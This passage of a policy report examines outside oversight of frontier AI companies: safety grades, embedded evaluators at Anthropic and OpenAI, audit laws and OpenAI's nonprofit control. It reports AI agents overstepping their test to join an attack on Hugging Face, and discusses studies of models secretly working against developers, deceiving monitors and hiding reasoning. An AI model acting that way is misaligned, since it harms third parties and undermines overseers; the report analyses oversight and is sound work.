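Companies took some of the easy steps on this list and none of the hard ones. Over the same period, the four largest American developers being graded weakened their promises to pause. Testing also got worse in one respect. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants to see whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A year later, reviewers found that no company had run such trials on the flagship model being graded.

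Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the most likely case of the grades changing what a company did. After the July 2025 edition, Anthropic shared details of the policy with the institute, promised to publish it, and then did. But that same month more than 30 organisations and experts, including the institute, joined a campaign for companies to publish these policies, and SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, became law soon afterwards. OpenAI had published its own policy earlier, after journalists revealed how strictly it stopped former staff from criticising the company.

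Safety frameworks are weaker evidence. The institute praised Meta and xAI for publishing theirs, but both had promised to do so in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the first Index. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists 12 companies with published frameworks. Seven of them, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, have never appeared in the Index, and four of the nine companies in the latest edition have no framework. Appearing in the Index is therefore a poor predictor of whether a company has published one.

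The Index's clearest effect has been on whether companies answer its survey, since only the institute was asking them to. Tegmark has cited the rising number of responses as a sign that companies take the Index seriously. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported his other example, that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. In July 2026 Tegmark said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. The number of responses has since stopped growing. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced five responses for the institute as "a win for transparency". There were five again in July 2026, as Meta joined and xAI dropped out. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) asked the companies about their December grades, Google DeepMind gave a general assurance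 about safety and xAI sent what looked like an automated insult.

The Index may have had effects that this comparison misses. It covers nearly all the leading developers, so there is no good comparison group of similar companies without grades. A safety team could also use a bad grade to win an internal argument without outsiders knowing.

Gender Shades probably worked better because companies could profit from fixing the problem it exposed. Recognising more people correctly made their products better, so b, the benefit to the company, was large, and the fix took only months. Making a danger threshold measurable hurts a developer's business, because it becomes harder to release a model that crosses the threshold. A C+ is also not embarrassing enough to make a developer accept that, especially when no rival has a better grade.

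Buolamwini and Gebru tested the companies' products, using access that any customer could buy, and found a specific fault that other researchers could check and a company could fix. The Index, by contrast, mostly grades documents, and a company that dislikes its grade can dispute the weights, blame the panel or publish another document. A grader would have to test the models directly to produce a result as hard to dispute as an error rate, and testing for the most dangerous abilities often requires access that only the developer can give.

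## Outside testing and auditing of AI companies

Some outsiders get that access by agreement with the developer. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Such an evaluator can learn far more about a company than a grader who reads its documents, but the company sets the terms of the access.

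Early evaluators had very little access to the models they tested. In 2023 the group that became METR tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. It cautioned that a reliable judgement would require the final version of the model and the ability to fine-tune it, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR later described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and said it had no formal agreement with any developer. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI was arranging outside tests of several dangerous abilities, including deception and hacking, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Those tests measured what a model could do and did not assess how carefully the company had built it.

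### What the company controls at each step

Before an evaluation, the evaluator and the company negotiate which models the evaluator will examine and which claims it will check. The company can refuse any subject. In October 2026 METR published a proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the intentions of a model's developer. The next month OpenAI agreed to a study of one training run. Even if that study found no problems, it would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually settle such terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees.

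The evaluator then needs access to, at a minimum, the product any customer can buy. Access can also include unreleased models, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, training data, source code and conversations with staff. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also control the physical setting. When METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI that summer, they worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

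Evaluators have the most freedom during testing, since they usually choose their own methods, but the company decides how long they have. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR. OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, rightly thought the report incomplete, but the public learned from it how large the incident had been. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later, said reading it was a moment of shock.

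The company reviews the draft before publication, with good reason, since a report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers and one on its design could help rivals. But the review also lets the company remove anything embarrassing. Evaluators can reduce this problem by telling readers how much is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, lists the private evidence METR used, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

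METR and Redwood had less favourable terms for their summer pilot at OpenAI. The company received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own authority. The pilot found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, although OpenAI was already expanding that monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

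The right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in four of ten studies. If companies can veto publication and block three of those four, the public sees seven reports, only one of which describes a serious problem. Even if every published report is accurate, the apparent rate of serious problems is 14%, when the true rate is 40%.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

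On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. They have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague.

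METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In return, the six evaluators accept binding confidentiality terms. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the material they are given.

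The exception for architecture could turn out to be important, because a change of architecture can make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, and an evaluator would want to know about that early. Anthropic withholds such details because METR also works with its competitors, but says it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. In the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. How much to trust other evaluators' published findings therefore depends on the evaluator's tier.

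Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom banking regulators place permanently inside the largest banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic does not have to renew METR's access or act on its findings. METR now has about as much information as any outsider has had, but its only power over the company is the embarrassment it could cause.

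### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Legal form | What it examines | Limits on publication |
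|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Nonprofit | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | No veto; redactions in narrow, fixed categories |
| METR, at OpenAI | Nonprofit | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
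| Transluce, at OpenAI | Nonprofit | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | For-profit company | The internal workings of models during training | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has agreed to examine one run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for success at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run and test successive versions of the model. A second METR study, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further talks about scope. OpenAI's announcement also allows the company to request delays to publication, which could matter if a report were due shortly before a release.

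Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. thezvi quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, along with those for Transluce, whose first study lasts six weeks.

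Critics compared the evaluators' access with that of a real employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She said interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to meet people who are not on the approved list, and that the industry has no standards yet for such arrangements. OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

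No law forced OpenAI to admit anyone, and access to source code, training data and unreleased models is much more than outsiders had in 2023. But the programme is not what Altman promised. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee, then accepted less in November, which shows how weak an evaluator's bargaining position is when the alternative is no access. thezvi identifies a more basic gap, which is that none of the four studies examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework. A legislator would probably want to know that first.

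### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies, but they give it significant free model access, which would otherwise be a large expense. A developer therefore cannot cut METR's funding, but it can make METR's work harder by restricting that access.

Apollo was part of a nonprofit until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing and would be hard to meet as a charity. It also set up a team to sell products that monitor AI agents. The leading developers are its obvious customers, which could encourage leniency, but it also has a commercial interest in finding that existing monitoring is inadequate.

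Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its staff will use Goodfire's own software to help OpenAI debug its models, an arrangement thezvi likens to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping a developer understand its models may well make them safer, but a consultant who does this should not get credit for telling the public whether the developer can be trusted.

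### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. It also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* printed its statement in full. Korbak says the only reason the company gave, verbally and without details, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote, as quoted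 in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives some of the background to the dismissals. After The Information reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its investigators suspected that the three had passed design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher whom METR had hired for the Hugging Face investigation, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

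All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and says the version Greenblatt received contained no company secrets. Wang, by contrast, says the stated reason was repeated access to an executive's email, which Wang had asked the company to switch off nearly a year earlier. OpenAI told the newspaper it had no problem with the access itself.

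Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company is entitled to protect trade secrets, and a leak of a new architecture would be serious. But the effect on evaluators is much the same whoever is right. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If staff do not know which conversations could get them dismissed, the cautious choice is to avoid evaluators altogether, even if the company never intended that. Korbak has asked for written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, which would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff. Anthropic's instruction to share everything outside a few named categories is one such rule.

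### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators get such different access that readers need a way to judge how much weight to give a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. It defines an audit as a process in which a third party with deep and secure access to private information rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and measures the company's practices against relevant standards.

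| Level | What the auditor can speak to | Can anyone do it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes; the best practice as of January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions taken on trust | Not yet |
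| AAL-4 | All of this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

The top level of auditing is hard to achieve because a company could show the auditor a well-behaved model while running another one elsewhere. To rule that out, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power as well as read its files. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for research into how to do this.

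METR's work at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, since it covers the company's practices as a whole and does not rely only on what managers choose to hand over. OpenAI's agreements are probably still nearer to AAL-1. They go deeper into particular systems than most earlier tests did, but each covers one part of the company, and OpenAI decides whom the evaluators can interview. These placements are rough, because only the evaluators know how the access works from day to day.

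The scale is useful even if people disagree about where an audit falls on it. A company that announces an "independent assessment" gets the same headline whether the assessors had six weeks of limited access or a year of full access, and a stated level would show the difference. It would also help if findings expired. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. They suggest that each audit state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change.

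Many of the people behind the paper work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would gain if companies had to hire more evaluators. This is a stronger reason to scrutinise the paper's claim that the world needs a large auditing industry than to doubt its account of what auditors currently cannot see.

### When the law requires an audit

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. The suit alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its models. A state that sues can ask a court to order a company to hand over documents, whereas an evaluator has to negotiate for them. A legal duty to undergo audits would give evaluators some of that power, because the company could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to sign a contract.

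Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the change as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

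The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 and cover much the same large developers as California's law. Each year the developer must hire a qualified third party to check whether it has complied with its own safety framework. State officials receive the full report, and the public receives a redacted summary (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer has 30 days to publish, according to a fact sheet by the software distributor Carahsoft. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

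An audit against a company's own framework is easier to pass when the framework is vague. An auditor could have checked whether Anthropic kept its old promise to pause training, but the company could satisfy its current promise to "strongly consider" a pause by holding a meeting. A law like SB 315 therefore gives companies another reason to write vaguely. Such a law also does nothing about promises that are clear but too weak.

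The draft Great American AI Act would license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. The federal bill would also suspend some state AI laws for three years.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor asks | Does the company do what its framework says? | Are the company's precautions good enough? |
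| Who can audit | A qualified third party with no financial interest in the developer | A private body with a licence |
| Main weakness | A company can pass with a weak framework | Nobody has agreed what counts as good enough |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law; audits start in January 2028 | Not passed |

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, but that TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that it would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is overstated for Illinois, where the auditor mostly compares conduct with a text. It applies much better to the federal draft, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same safeguards against biological misuse suffice, and no accepted threshold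 would settle the matter.

Even so, an adequacy audit checks what matters to the public, which is whether a company's safeguards are good enough. A legislature could start with compliance audits and add minimum requirements as evaluators learn what good practice is, much as Illinois added audits to what California had already required. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, thought that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. The accounting firms have experience of checking whether a company follows its procedures, but much less of judging whether a model could deceive its monitors.

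Even if an audit were certain to catch a violation, a $3 million fine would be minor for a company with tens of billions in revenue. As with California's law, publicity will probably matter more than the fines.

The federal draft will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Its sponsors, one from each party, could reintroduce it, but the Democratic leaders who opposed the June version will then control both houses.

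### A market for regulators

The idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their scheme, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer has to hire a regulator but can choose which one. The regulators develop their own methods and compete for business, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

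Competition among private firms is supposed to produce better and cheaper oversight methods than a single agency would, and the firms can pay salaries that agencies cannot. The scheme also sensibly lets elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question, while specialists work out how to measure and reduce it.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, would certify AI developers. In exchange, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball objects to the state deciding which models a company may release, so he would have it oversee the certifiers instead.

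Legal protection gives companies a reason to join without being required to, and a clear standard may be fairer to them than a jury's verdict after an accident. But people harmed by a certified company's customers could lose a claim against the developer. The public could still be better off if certification made such harm much rarer. If the certifiers were lax, victims would have neither protection nor compensation. The federal draft is closer to Clark and Hadfield's version because it would make the audits compulsory.

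Both proposals rely on the government noticing when a private body does poor work. It could do this for common harms by counting them. A regulator whose clients' chatbots gave twice as much dangerous medical advice as everyone else's would soon stand out. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the government will accept a 1% chance of disaster each year. A private regulator that kept to this limit would go ten years without a disaster about 90% of the time. One that let the risk double to 2% would still do so about 82% of the time. A decade of results would hardly distinguish the two, and a disaster might have happened by then. The government would have to judge the private regulators by their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

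### Auditors who compete for clients

A more familiar problem is that auditors want repeat business from the companies they audit. Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, are an example. Investors generally paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Many American rules also required or encouraged institutions to hold highly rated bonds, so issuers needed a good rating whether or not investors found it informative.

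The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's, one of the three main credit rating agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. One cause was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country, a mistake that many investors made with their own money. Another was that issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies knew that a bank unhappy with one agency's opinion could take its business to another.

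Shopping around for an auditor can distort the outcome even if every auditor is honest and keeps to its usual standards. Suppose a developer's safeguards are doubtful, and each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of judging them adequate. A developer that must accept the auditor it is assigned has a 20% chance of passing, while one that can quietly consult all five and hire the most favourable has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵).

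The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random selection of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. Auditors had tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. The new rules made them about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants went on to pollute less.

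The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Rechecking a chimney is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about whether an AI model would deceive its developer. Still, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that the same kind of auditor, doing the same job, reports differently depending on who hires them.

AI auditors may be more exposed to this pressure than accountants are. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. A specialist AI auditor might have only five or six possible clients worldwide, so offending one could cost it a fifth of its income. For now, good evaluators are scarce, which gives them leverage over developers that need a credible audit. Supporters of mandatory audits want more firms to enter the market, but that leverage will shrink as they do.

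Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one. People moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have to wait for a period first. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that do not leave them dependent on the companies they judge. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to supervise the whole industry. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could strip a bad auditor of accreditation.

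SB 315 includes only part of this. Its ban on financial interests stops auditors from owning shares in the developer, but the developer still picks its auditor and can switch to another the following year. Under federal licensing, auditors would risk losing their licence as well as a client, though the threat would be credible only if officials rechecked enough of their work. Illinois could get some of the same benefit more simply by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself before the first audits fall due in 2028.

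## Nonprofit control of an AI company

A charity that controls an AI company can insist on access that an outside evaluator would have to negotiate. Its directors can in principle read any document, delay the release of any model and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that a charity controls, so its history is the main evidence on whether the arrangement works.

### The charity and its subsidiary

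Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Musk was the main early donor. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) puts his gifts at about $38 million.

Gifts of that size could not pay for the computing power that large models need, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. OpenAI capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its initial investment, and the charity had a right to any profits above the caps. On the first $1 billion, the charity would have received none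 of these profits until Microsoft had made $100 billion. Microsoft got no seat on the charity's board, which kept full authority over the subsidiary.

The charity kept its legal power but did less and less itself. Its yearly spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The subsidiary now had the staff, the models and the income.

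### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

The directors had acted within their powers, and neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. The dismissal also put at risk a deal in which many of them expected to sell shares, and which valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors considered suing and could refuse to put in more money. Microsoft was in the strongest position because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and held rights to use OpenAI's technology.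 If the staff had joined Microsoft, it could have continued much of the work outside the charity's control.

A rough calculation shows why the board gave in. Suppose the directors think the company would do 60 units of good for the mission under Altman, 100 under a new chief executive if the staff stay, and 10 if most of them leave. Dismissing Altman then makes sense only if the chance of the staff staying is at least 56% (50 ÷ 90). After more than 90% of employees had signed the letter, the directors could no longer believe the chance was that high.

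The board also lacked information, and directors are badly placed to judge a chief executive they rely on for facts. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that he was not telling the truth.

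The episode is an imperfect test of safety oversight, because the board never said a particular model was dangerous. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety. The directors gave staff almost no details. A specific reason that engineers could check might have kept more of them on the board's side, though it would not have changed what they stood to lose financially.

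In late 2024, several investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit. They had no power to change the charity's constitution, but the condition gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to change its structure.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities based or incorporated in their states. The Delaware office had opened a review in October 2024 and hired its own financial adviser. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

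The table follows Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers, a former OpenAI employee and staff of Encode, and it opposed the restructuring.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Managed it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints its directors and approves safety and security decisions |
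| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that is close to AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept in OpenAI's published charter |

OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain judged the outcome much better than that proposal but worse than the old structure. That seems right, although the old structure had already failed when its board tried to use it. The two state officials did more than the nonprofit to preserve its remaining powers.

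### What the foundation can do now

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that vote on directors. Only the foundation's own board can decide to give up the special shares.

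Ordinary shareholders can also remove directors, but this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If it opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74). If new share issues cut the foundation's holding to 15%, that figure would fall to 78%. The foundation would still choose the replacement, so shareholders could remove a director they considered too cautious but could not appoint a bolder one themselves.

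The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, holds day-to-day power over safety. It can demand further safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own safety framework. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same papers. On safety and security questions, the company's legal charter requires the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

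That rule is unusually strict for a public benefit corporation, whose directors normally balance a public purpose against profit. But its scope is unclear because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security question. A board document of September 2024 and a contract with the company set out the committee's powers, and OpenAI has published neither. The rule clearly covers a decision to release a model, but it may not cover lobbying against a safety law, where OpenAI's commercial interests and its mission could also conflict.

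The foundation can use the company's staff, research and models free of charge. If they disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee this arrangement. Delaware's represents the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a move out of the state. The California office can hire experts to examine such a change at the foundation's expense, and can meet members of the foundation's board twice a year and senior company managers every quarter.

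An attorney general who is notified of a change cannot veto it, and would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court to stop it. Disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI does not have to give notice before releasing a model, however dangerous the model is. Because the memorandum binds only OpenAI and the state, it gives no rights to a campaign group that spots a breach, though the group can complain.

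### Musk v. Altman

In 2024 Musk sued as a former donor to enforce the charity's mission, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had unjustly enriched themselves by straying from it. Legum reports that he asked for $134 billion in damages and for OpenAI to become a nonprofit again. Altman replied that Musk wanted to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, xAI.

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", and remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite those risks, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk lost in May because he had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims. He had sued five years after OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary.

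Because the ruling was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promises, whether a laboratory that raised money as a charity may turn its main work into a company mostly owned by investors, or how far a donor can hold it to its original purpose. The case also did not test whether the 2025 terms are strong enough. The attorneys general keep their rights under those terms, and after this result they are the only people in a good position to use them.

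The trial was still useful to outsiders because it put OpenAI's directors and former executives under oath. Without the trial, the public might not know whether the Safety and Security Committee had ever delayed anything.

### Models the committee has delayed

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Other models were late because the committee had asked for more data before its final review. Kolter said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) published the testimony in a review of the restructuring's first year and called it encouraging.

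This is the best evidence that a nonprofit body has held back a frontier model. There is no equally clear example of an open letter, grade or outside test doing so. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the restructuring, so the delays may have happened before it too. The committee is not known to have permanently stopped a model.

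The lack of resistance could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A harder test would be if the committee wanted three more months when a rival was about to release a better model. Still, a power to delay is probably easier to use than a power to dismiss. A few weeks' wait gives employees little reason to resign or investors to withdraw, so the committee is unlikely to face the threats that defeated the board in 2023.

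The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a different doubt about the committee's oversight. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of the models' hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed such tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Either its members knew and allowed the tests to go on, or the company had failed to inform them. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

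The attack happened before the models were released, so a power to halt releases could not have stopped it. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded closer monitoring of tests. But to do that, its part-time directors would have had to know what thousands of employees and their agents were doing from week to week.

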